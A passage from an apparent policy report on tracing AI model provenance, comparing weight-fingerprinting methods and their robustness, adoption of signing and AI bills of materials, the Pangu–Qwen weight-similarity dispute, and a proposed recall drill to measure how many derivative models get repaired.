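Results vary a lot between methods. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning completely erased an older mark called Chain&Hash, while KinGuard's own mark survived both fine-tuning and merging. Most models marked with the *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) method kept their marks after fine-tuning, and the marks also survived compression. The *FPEdit* (2025) mark worked at least 99 percent of the time when the marked model made up 80 percent or more of a merge, but only 58 percent of the time when it made up 70 percent. *SELF* (2025), which uses patterns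 already in the weights, could still recognise Llama 2 after fine-tuning heavy enough to damage its performance.

The inventors ran these tests themselves, and independent results have been less favorable, as they were for tamper-resistant safeguards. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a determined attacker could completely defeat most existing schemes while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints are therefore good for identifying a copy whose owner made no effort to hide its origin, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that a model isn't a copy.

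Adoption is a bigger obstacle for now. Only about 14 percent of each group surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues used any tool for tracing ancestry, and bills of materials for AI are not yet widely used. Signing a model helps only if someone checks the signature, and Nguyen and colleagues found no such check in the recurring patterns they studied.

### Copies that nobody can examine

Provenance is most useful to people who want to act responsibly, such as a hospital checking whether its robot needs a repair or a developer warning people who built on a faulty model. It also helps investigators. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Outsiders could make the comparison only because the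 weights of both models were available. With Cursor's hosted model, they had to rely on a name the company left visible.

None of these tools can stop an army or a criminal group from running a private copy. Either can ignore the signature and never write a bill of materials, and nobody can fingerprint weights on a computer they can't reach. A company can also distil a model instead of copying it, and comparing the weights won't reveal this.

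If someone copies ETH Zurich's training pipeline and trains a new walking policy from a different random start, comparing the new policy's weights with those of ETH's policies would probably show no relationship. To trace the copying, an investigator would need the copied code itself, or settings as distinctive as those that Unitree RL Gym shares with legged_gym.

A recall drill would show whether provenance works for those who cooperate. The publishers of 50 base models could each announce a harmless test flaw and supply a fix, then count how many derivatives their owners find and repair within 90 days:

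share repaired = share found × share of those repaired

If owners find 60 percent of the affected copies and repair half of those, 30 percent end up safe. Comparing projects that keep bills of materials with similar projects that don't would show how much the lists help. Independent researchers could test fingerprints on disguised derivatives and several thousand unrelated models, to measure how many copies the fingerprints miss and how many developers would be wrongly accused. Unitree could run a smaller drill by listing each robot model's components, predicting from the lists which models share the 2026 flaws, and testing one robot of each model.
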